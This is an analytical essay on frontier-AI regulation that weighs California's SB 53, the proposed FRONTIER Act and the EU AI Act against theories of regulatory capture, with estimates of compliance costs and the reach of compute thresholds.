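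The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised the opposite objection to Perault's against SB 53. They argued that the bill should focus "on model risk, not developer size", because a small company can also build a dangerous model. They quoted the working group, which had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones.

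SB 53 partly meets this objection, because small frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects their employees who report serious dangers. But these duties are weaker than they look, because no civil penalty enforces them. They also don't apply to a developer that builds a dangerous model with too little compute to count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

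Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. They say strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and they would still regulate the leading companies because the most advanced systems will pose risks of their own.

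Disclosure by the largest developers could also warn legislators about what smaller developers will build later. If OpenAI reports that its newest model can help a novice make a pathogen, legislators know to prepare for cheaper models that can do the same. This works only when small developers reach a capability after the large ones. A small laboratory that specialized in biology might get there first, and OpenAI's reports would not reveal it.

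Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of the rule. They accept that an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers may be appropriate for encouraging startups, but for preventing misuse they suggest looking at what a model can do. A legislature that wants both could exempt small companies from writing frameworks and paying auditors, but require any developer whose model shows a specified dangerous capability to report it. That would bring some startups back under the law and give them a reason not to test their models, which is the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about.

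## The case that companies capture rules by weakening them

Some critics agree with Sacks that AI companies try to shape the law in their own favor, but think the leading companies mainly seek weaker duties, longer delays and wider exemptions. On this view, warnings that a rule will hurt startups can also help large companies, because legislators may respond by weakening the rule for everyone.

Suppose a proposed law would cost each of five large developers $20 million a year and each of 100 startups $50,000. The large developers would pay $100 million in total and the startups $5 million. Legislators who worry about the startups could exempt them and keep the rest of the law. If they drop the whole law instead, the large developers get about 95% of the savings.

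One test of such a warning is therefore whether the person giving it would settle for an exemption. Perault's proposal would also lighten the largest developers' duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to treating developers differently by size, though on safety grounds.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that an industry can complain of regulatory capture to defeat a regulation, so officials who repeat the complaint may be helping the industry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, also question the sincerity of some accusations that serve the accuser's interests, and include Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. They cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimize deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. But a self-interested accusation can still be true, since a venture capital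 firm that may profit from weak rules can also be right about what the rules cost startups.

### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues studied industry influence on AI policy because earlier discussions had often mentioned capture only in passing. Their definition of capture covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep competitors out. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, research organizations and civil society, most of them American. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

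The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports that they most often chose the first six below:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that safety and innovation conflict |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
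| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Contributing to election campaigns |

Most of the experts feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet trying to keep out competitors through regulation because they had not commercialized their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic now earns billions of dollars a year. The other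 doubter thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

A former congressional staffer described something closer to raising rivals' costs. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending and its competitors have to meet the same standard. The interviews therefore also give the first view some support.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Capture would be hard to identify, because the experts named 14 different goals for regulation. If a legislature gives up some safety for faster innovation, people may disagree about whether that is capture or good policy, depending on whether they care more about safety or innovation.

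### The arguments in the news

Agenda-setting means steering which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies regularly warned policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Two years later, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count such arguments in news coverage.

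The researchers examined 100 articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from the periods around four events: the UK's AI summit and the negotiations over the EU AI Act in late 2023 and early 2024, the South Korean summit in 2024, and the Paris summit in 2025. They drew the other 25 at random from a collection they had built up while discussing regulatory capture. Two team members read each article separately and marked any of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying or private meetings. They also recorded the arguments used to justify capture, then compared notes and agreed on final labels.

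The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. In 49 articles, it also found an argument used to justify them. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind other countries, came third. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the thinking behind such appeals the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight so that it can dominate AI. Abiri argues that the security problems are real but require stronger rules.

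All three arguments would justify lighter duties for Google as readily as for a small laboratory. Birhane and colleagues' list of mechanisms also includes large companies organizing or using small ones to oppose a policy, a tactic that fits the worry about startups.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Labeling the articles also required a lot of judgment. Before comparing notes, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35 others.

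The list is also broader than regulatory capture in the usual sense. One of the most frequent labels was for companies that disregard existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Training a model on pirated books, for example, may break the law without changing it. So the results don't mean that 89 of the 100 articles described companies capturing a rule, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

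### What companies tell regulators

Companies know more about their models than officials do, and nine of Wei and colleagues' experts worried about how companies use that advantage. A company could use it in public comments, which US federal agencies must consider before issuing most rules. It might submit so much technical material that an agency comes to depend on the company's account of the facts.

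*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, a comment from a civil society organization cited more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

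Companies were also not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society organizations and 10 were businesses.

These findings count against one route to capture but have little bearing on the others. An official may give more weight to an uncited claim from OpenAI than to a well-referenced one from a university. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them. Tran and colleagues also note earlier research, not about AI, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final federal rules. They could not tell from their own data whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation.

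### Safety work as a reason to wait

Companies can also use their safety work to argue against legislation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how they do this with evaluations, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do. In a typical safety framework, a company promises to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability. The promise works only if the company's tests can detect that level, so companies present their evaluations as rigorous.

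When legislators propose binding rules, however, companies describe the same science as immature. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 called the field's newness "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the federal government that evaluation methods were "nascent" and that officials should help develop them. Yew and Judge see a loop in which the field's immaturity justifies more research, and the research makes evaluations look more rigorous, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient.

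A company that finds a flaw in one of its tests can revise its own framework within weeks, while a legislature might take years to amend a statute. That is a fair reason to keep the details of testing out of the law, but it doesn't justify relying entirely on voluntary promises. SB 53 falls between detailed legal requirements and voluntary promises, since it binds a large developer to a framework that the developer writes itself.

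Yew and Judge make a similar argument about open models. In 2021, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and the final Act exempts many open-source systems. A company can benefit from this exemption if officials accept a loose definition of "open source". Meta called its Llama models open source even though others disputed that they qualified. But the exemption can also help a startup that releases its own open model, so a weaker rule doesn't necessarily favor the largest companies.

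Yew and Judge argue that an official should ask both whether a safety technique makes a model safer and how it affects the company's legal duties. They do not claim that evaluations or other such techniques are ineffective, or that companies adopt them in bad faith.

### Disclosure as a remedy

A disclosure mandate could reduce companies' influence if that influence comes partly from knowing more than officials do. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting and monitoring requirements for this reason. Their argument runs counter to the usual suspicion of such mandates, since a report that Andreessen Horowitz might regard as a burden on competition would help protect against capture.

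The protection works only if someone outside the industry can check the reports. A company that now withholds unflattering test results could leave them out of a required report or describe them vaguely. Wei and colleagues therefore put more weight on building technical expertise in government and civil society. They also recommend funding for academics and auditors that doesn't come from AI companies, public computing infrastructure for researchers, and independent review of new rules. Other groups should be able to take part before officials write a first draft, because the draft determines much of what people later argue about.

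The experts considered lobbying transparency less promising. Most doubted that it would be enough to curb industry influence, and many thought that nothing would do much about officials' admiration for technology executives.

### What interviews and news reports can't measure

Interviews are a sensible way to study influence because so much of it happens in private, and an expert who has attended the dinners can describe what public records leave out. But the experts reported what they had seen or believed, and Wei and colleagues recruited them partly through personal referrals. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, which shows that the concern was widespread in this group but not that agenda-setting changed more laws than campaign donations did.

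News reports have the opposite weakness. They cover what companies and officials say in public but miss private meetings that journalists never hear about. They can show that an argument was common before a government weakened a rule, but the government may have acted for other reasons.

Neither method measures competition. To find out whether a disclosure law entrenches incumbents, researchers would need to know whether it led startups to close, raise less money or give up plans to train their own models. They might compare similar companies just above and just below a coverage threshold. Wei and colleagues finished their interviews in February 2024, and Birhane and colleagues' Reuters sample ends in March 2025. By either date, SB 53 was not yet law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so neither group could have observed those rules' effects on startups.

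### Too heavy for rivals or too light for leaders

The two theories of capture predict different laws. If incumbents use regulation to hold back rivals, the rules should cover smaller companies and cost them proportionately more. If incumbents use their influence to protect themselves, the rules should require little of the largest companies, take effect late or be dropped.

Several recent changes fit the second prediction better. California dropped its audit requirement and New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and both cut their maximum penalties. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2025) called the decision troubling because it came just after US Vice President JD Vance had attacked AI regulation at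 the Paris summit. Birhane and colleagues also cite the delay of the UK's AI bill and the weakening of the EU's code of practice during drafting.

But a rule can suit an industry even if the industry did not bring it about, as Tran and colleagues note, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. For example, legislators may have dropped California's audit requirement because they doubted that there were enough qualified auditors.

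Companies' opposition to a law is also limited evidence that they want weak rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that much of the technology industry fought SB 1047, although the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. That opposition fits the theory that companies want weak rules, but a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have opposed the bill too, since it would have gained little from a law that didn't apply to its smaller rivals.

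Weaker rules can even help a challenger. Two of Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the startup Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU AI Act that would have covered the company. The exemption might have harmed the public interest while increasing competition, because Mistral was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Preemption could fit either theory, depending on the federal law that replaces the state ones. A federal law with few duties would mostly relieve the leading companies. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules but require more of the largest developers than California does.

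Moving duties from developers to the businesses that use their models would fit parts of both theories. OpenAI would have less to do, while a startup that built a medical chatbot on OpenAI's model would have to test it and document the results. The startup is OpenAI's customer, not its rival, so the rule would burden small companies without directly protecting OpenAI from competition. The rule might not make AI safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and specialists that adapt it, and finds that a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialists can make the technology less safe. It also finds that suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation.

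## What compliance costs, and for firms of what size

Salop and Scheffman's model allows for paperwork to deter challengers, but whether it does depends on how much the paperwork costs. The most commonly quoted estimates are for a different set of rules, which cover what the EU AI Act calls high-risk systems, meaning software for particular sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a place at a school. Such a system might cost €170,000 to develop. A frontier model costs hundreds of times as much to train, and its developer has different duties.

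### High-risk systems in Europe

Most European estimates start from a single study ordered by the European Commission. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used a method from Germany's Federal Statistical Office. They listed the tasks each rule creates, estimated the minutes each task takes and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour, then added the cost of outside purchases and extra staff. For an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, the total came to €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost.

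Keeping records and providing information, the two requirements closest to a disclosure mandate, accounted for €8,017 of that. The largest item, at €10,733, was ensuring the product was accurate and robust, and nearly half of it would go to outside security testers. Accuracy and robustness, together with human oversight, made up almost two-thirds of the total.

Renda and colleagues estimate that compliance would cost €18,629 in 2025, or 11% of the development cost, after subtracting work that companies already do and allowing for experience. The subtraction is fairly speculative because they didn't measure what any company did. They assumed that the industry with the most experience of handling data would avoid half the cost and that other industries would avoid less.

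A company may also need a quality management system, a set of documented internal procedures for making sure its products follow the rules. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have its first product assessed. Maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year, mostly for the salary of one compliance employee. A company that already had a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and have the product assessed. These figures come from one expert on medical software at Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought them the most realistic.

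For smaller companies, the study used a simple formula:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

The fixed part of the compliance cost is about €167,000 to €236,000. The variable part rises with the number of employees and is about €97,000 to €166,000 for a company with 100. A company with ten employees would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000 in total, or at least €17,700 per employee. A company with 100 employees would pay €264,400 to €401,450, or at most about €4,000 per employee.

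That is the pattern Perault describes, but Renda and colleagues partly assumed it by treating half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed, because the true proportion was unknown. However, they left out sales lost while waiting for certification and fees for outside lawyers, which probably weigh most on companies without in-house lawyers. They concluded that the set-up cost might deter new companies from making high-risk systems and would have less effect on companies that had already invested. They also cautioned against overstating the harm.

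### The disputed 17%

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, derived a much larger figure from these estimates in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021). It wrote that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI, and put the total cost at €31 billion over five years, including €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

The study's researchers objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the work. They wrote that the Center had probably multiplied 17% by their highest forecast of European AI investment. The arithmetic fits, since the forecasts for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and the full 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the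 requirements. With both corrections, the study's figure for Europe in 2025 is €726 million, or about €1.5 billion including certification.

CEPS is clearly right on this point, because a cost that falls on one product in ten is not a cost on all spending. But the 10% figure is a guess, and the Commission's range was 5% to 15%.

The argument over small companies is more evenly balanced. The Center warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which covers the most expensive new quality management system and a year's maintenance. The Commission told Tech Monitor that this would be a "truly exceptional case", since most affected companies already had such systems under product safety law. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the Commission left the systems out of its assessment for that reason, and that its staff called including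 them "misleading". The Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* therefore lists a one-off cost of only €6,000 to €7,000 per application to comply, and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance.

The Commission's answer is convincing for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a startup that writes software for grading exams. Renda and colleagues themselves expected many companies in lightly regulated industries to need a new system, and called the expense a barrier to entry. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a later, higher estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which calculated in 2024 that a high-risk AI system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards.

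| Estimate for one high-risk product | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €9,000–14,500 at the start | Complying and verifying, without a new quality management system |
| Renda and colleagues, basic requirements | €29,277 a year, or €18,629 after subtracting usual practice | Data, records, information, oversight and testing |
| Renda and colleagues, new quality system | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | A company with 100 employees |
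| Center for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 | The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance |
| German Federal Statistical Office | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | Complying with the high-risk rules |

These costs could favor a large software company over a startup selling the same product. But such a startup is usually OpenAI's customer, not its rival, so the figures are weak evidence that disclosure rules protect frontier model developers.

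### What frontier developers would pay for anyway

Official figures for frontier developers are much scarcer. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, analyzing SB 53 in August 2025, estimated only the state's costs. It expected the Department of Justice to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff, and put the cost of planning CalCompute at $2.5 million. It gave no figure for developers, even though the bill then still required outside audits. The EU's code of practice gives no figure either, stating only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

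The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the added cost of evaluations, technical documentation and quality management for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The estimate was based on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, chosen as the most "heavy-handed" text then under negotiation, so the results don't apply directly to the final Act.

Even without a dependable total, we can separate the costs a developer would pay anyway from those the rule adds.

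Writing the required documents is probably the cheapest part of compliance. The short report that California requires from smaller frontier developers consists of facts they already have, such as a model's release date. Large developers must write much more, but the leading ones had mostly done so before the law required it. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Anthropic had an interest in making the law look cheap, but the companies' documents were public, so anyone could check. For these companies, the extra work is largely legal. For example, a developer that redacts a document has to justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

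A developer that sells to banks and hospitals has to test what its model can do even if no law requires it, but it has less commercial reason to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, point out that such tests rely heavily on human experts, and that a large company could afford them when a smaller one might not. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test, so developers decide how much to spend. The EU requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, which could be a substantial new cost for a company with a small safety team.

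**Audits.** Few developers would pay for a yearly compliance audit if no law required it. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor needs financial independence and experience with specialists in frontier-model safety, so few firms will qualify at first. Renda and colleagues expected the same problem with European certification, where a few approved bodies would face a rush of applicants and could charge high prices. A company that became a "large" developer after the law's first year would have only 90 days to hire an auditor, which would weaken its bargaining position.

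**Incident reporting.** A developer whose model weights are stolen would investigate even if no law required it. The law adds a deadline, a report and probably a lawyer. How often developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. In California, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act would count any unauthorized access. Developers would therefore probably file more reports under the federal law than under California's.

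A company's expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. If a large developer has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million penalty under California's SB 53, its expected cost is $20,000 a year. The federal bill's penalty of up to $1 million a day could reach $30 million in a month. Industry groups objected that SB 53 could impose $1 million for a "paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. SB 53 bases the amount on the severity of the violation, but uncertainty about the amount may still lead companies to buy the extra legal advice that Perault expects.

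For an established developer, most of the costs of complying with California's law are either ones it already pays or fairly small. Requiring audits and specialized tests would add to them. A challenger that has just grown large enough to face the law's full duties would pay more than an incumbent, because it may not have a framework or safety team yet.

### When a cost keeps a challenger out

A simple condition shows when such a cost would change a challenger's plans. Let P be the profit it expects before paying for development or compliance, K the cost of development, and F the extra cost of complying. Without the rule, the challenger enters the market if P is greater than K. With the rule, it enters only if

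P > K + F.

The rule therefore deters only challengers whose expected profit, P, lies between K and K + F. A company with P below K would have stayed out anyway, and one with P above K + F still enters but earns somewhat less.

For a frontier model, compliance costs usually change the decision to build only within a narrow range of expected earnings. Suppose the model costs $1 billion to build and compliance costs $15 million. The rule stops a company that expects to earn between $1 billion and $1.015 billion before subtracting those costs. Nobody can forecast earnings that precisely. If success would be worth $20 billion and investors put the chance of it at 10%, the expected value is $2 billion. Raising that chance by a tenth of a percentage point adds $20 million, more than the entire compliance cost.

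The band can be wide for a high-risk application. If K is €170,000 and the company has to spend €330,000 on a new quality management system, the rule deters any company expecting a profit between €170,000 and €500,000. If 100 possible products had expected profits spread evenly between zero and €1 million, companies would build 83 of them without the rule and 50 with it. If they could share one system among several products, they would build more than 50, because each product would carry only part of the cost.

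The band for frontier models could also widen as training gets cheaper. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold at tens of millions of euros. O'Keefe and Frazier give roughly $100 million for 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and note that better hardware keeps making any fixed threshold cheaper to reach. Auditors' fees may not fall as quickly. If K dropped to $20 million while F stayed at $15 million, the band would be three-quarters as wide as K. Financial thresholds in American law guard against this, but the EU uses compute thresholds without a financial test. Challengers there depend on the Commission to use its power to raise the systemic-risk threshold.

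An incumbent that has already spent K can't recover it by leaving, so it stays as long as its future profits exceed F. The same rule can therefore deter a newcomer without driving out an established company. A newcomer also has to pay much of F before it has many customers, so it needs lenders or investors to provide that money even if it would eventually make a profit.

F leaves out some risks, such as a federal suspension order under the FRONTIER Act. A challenger that saw a 1% chance of losing $2 billion in profit to such an order would value its venture $20 million lower, even if its paperwork cost nothing. An incumbent with several models and other sources of income could survive a suspension more easily.

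### How the denominator changes the headline

If the FRONTIER Act's duties cost $5 million a year, they would cost $15 million over the 36 months that the bill uses to classify developers. The $5 million is a hypothetical figure for comparing companies of different sizes, not an estimate.

| | At the "large" threshold | At the "very large" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $50 million | $5 billion |
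| AI spending over 36 months | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Assumed compliance cost | $15 million | $15 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.3% |
| Cost as a share of AI spending | 1.5% | 0.15% |

A $15 million compliance cost would equal 30% of a young company's revenue but only 0.3% of a giant's, and it would add 1.5% to the young company's spending. Opponents of the bill could truthfully cite the revenue figures, and supporters the spending figure.

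Compliance costs are better measured against spending than against revenue when the question is whether a company will enter, because K consists of spending. A company at the "large" threshold has spent $950 million more than it has earned, and investors have covered the difference. Compliance would raise that shortfall to $965 million, and an investor willing to cover $950 million is unlikely to refuse another $15 million. Revenue is the more useful comparison for a company that has to pay its bills from sales, such as a small software business.

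Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, measured the cost against profit. Voss (2022) calculated that a quality management system would reduce the profits of a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% by 40%. That implies a cost of €400,000, or 4% of turnover. Voss was right that this could badly hurt a small business in the first year, but most of it is a one-off expense. In later years, the €71,400 for maintenance would take about 7% of the same profit.

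The comparison between the two AI developers also slightly overstates the difference in burden, because a "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organization as well as an auditor. If its costs were four times as high, at $60 million over three years, they would still be only 1.2% of its revenue. The smaller company would bear a heavier burden relative to its size on either measure. Whether that burden would deter it depends on how accurate the $5 million estimate is. At $50 million a year, compliance would cost 15% of the smaller company's AI spending, which would give an investor reason to care.

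### AI that does the compliance work

Compliance may also become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, but they agree that AI systems will do much of the compliance work. They expect AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to run safety evaluations, attack other models to find their weaknesses, watch for security incidents and compile transparency reports. Agents could also track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures and correspond with regulators. These tasks make up most of the writing and much of the routine testing that compliance involves.

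Automation would still leave some compliance burdens. An AI agent can't guard a data center. Some tests need people, such as those in which human testers pose as attackers to look for risks that nobody has considered. And if a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation couldn't shorten the wait.

AI might let independent auditors charge less, but a developer couldn't replace them with its own model. Companies would also still need people to check the text AI drafts, since a false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law even if no person wrote it.

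O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers," under which some laws would take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a ban on the unauthorized export of the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%. The test would have to be available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation.

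A revenue threshold exempts some companies but doesn't limit what the rest pay to comply. An automatability trigger limits the compliance cost F for everyone, so it would keep the band of deterred challengers narrow even among small developers. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous model might arrive before the automated test does, and that regulators would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves. The idea seems better suited to expensive biological tests than to transparency reports, which are already cheap enough that waiting for better software would gain little.

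Large developers would probably benefit first from automated compliance. They can use their strongest models before releasing them, and they have engineers to build compliance tools around them. O'Keefe and Frazier also worry about regulators favoring companies that use approved tools. If only a few vendors sold those tools, they could charge high prices, and richer companies would get most of the benefit. They suggest starting such a scheme only when several vendors have a suitable product, and they mention subsidies for smaller laboratories. If few vendors sold the tool, a challenger might have to buy it from a competitor and let that competitor's software examine its unreleased model.

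Once the tools were widely available, however, small companies could gain more relative to their size. If software cut the assumed cost from $5 million a year to $2 million for everyone, the company at the "large" threshold would spend 12% of its revenue on compliance instead of 30%, and the "very large" company would spend 0.12% instead of 0.3%. Having the software two years earlier would save the "very large" company $6 million, less than a tenth of a percent of what it spends on AI in three years.

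## Whether coverage thresholds keep smaller developers out

Compliance costs can deter smaller developers only if the rules apply to them. American frontier-safety laws exempt small companies from the heavier duties by combining a compute threshold with a financial one, while the EU uses compute alone. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a compute threshold that only the richest companies could reach when legislators set it may be within a startup's budget a few years later.

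### Who exceeds the thresholds now

Most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, calculates it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data when a developer reports both. Otherwise it often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

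By around mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The others came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI and Saudi Aramco. Another 22 models may have passed that level.

Only two models on the list had estimates above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a much less certain 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI gave no figure for several of OpenAI's and Google's models, so more models may have exceeded the threshold. Training runs have grown since then. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* associates today's leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, ten times the American threshold.

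The EU's threshold therefore covers some companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI estimated that the first Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its successor took 2.1 × 10²⁵. If those estimates are right, the EU presumes that Mistral's models carry systemic risk, as it does for Google's, regardless of Mistral's much smaller revenue. Under California's law, a developer with the same models would not count as a frontier developer.

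### How many models will pass 10²⁶

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, figures that lawyers and policy analysts often repeat. The researchers projected the largest training run in each future year from trends in spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs. They then assumed that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, would follow roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many models would exceed each threshold.

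The main forecast assumes that the compute of the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%. The researchers also worked out two more extreme scenarios:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
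|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts used Epoch AI's main forecast to warn clients that growth in the number of models would bring "far more companies" under SB 53. But Epoch AI forecast the number of models, not the number of companies. Its 2025 list had 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 235 models would come from about 85 developers. The real number of developers could be much lower, because the model count is cumulative and OpenAI and Google will keep adding to it.

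However, the forecast may undercount small developers' models, because it includes only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a performance record, and theirs are less likely to qualify. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ operations, but counted only 156 of them as notable. If the largest runs grow as the main forecast assumes, they will use thousands of times 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Many models just above the 10²⁶ threshold, the ones a startup would be most likely to train, would then be too ordinary to count.

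In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

### Why a fixed threshold reaches poorer companies

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, put the cost of a 10²⁶ run at more than $100 million in 2024. In Epoch AI's historical data, spending on the largest run roughly tripled each year while its compute grew 4.6-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much training as it had a year earlier. Some of that gain came from running the same chips for longer. Suppose, then, that the price falls a little more slowly and halves every two years:

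| Year | Cost of 10²⁵ operations | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 2028 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 2030 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |

These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Even so, a startup with $40 million to spend on computing couldn't pay for a 10²⁶ run in 2026, but could in 2028, with $15 million left over. It would become a frontier developer without getting any closer to the leading companies, whose training runs would have grown too.

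In California, the startup would owe only the basic reports. The FRONTIER Act would require similar reports, but with heavy fines and the risk of a suspension order. In the EU, passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute brings the systemic-risk duties. If those duties cost $2 million, they would add 40% to the cost of a $5 million run, and by 2030 they would cost more than the run.

Compute thresholds become less reliable as compute gets cheaper and developers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Dangerous models may then fall below the threshold and harmless ones above it. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 addressed the efficiency gains by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little compute it used. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a minimum training cost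 of $100 million, which addressed falling prices instead.

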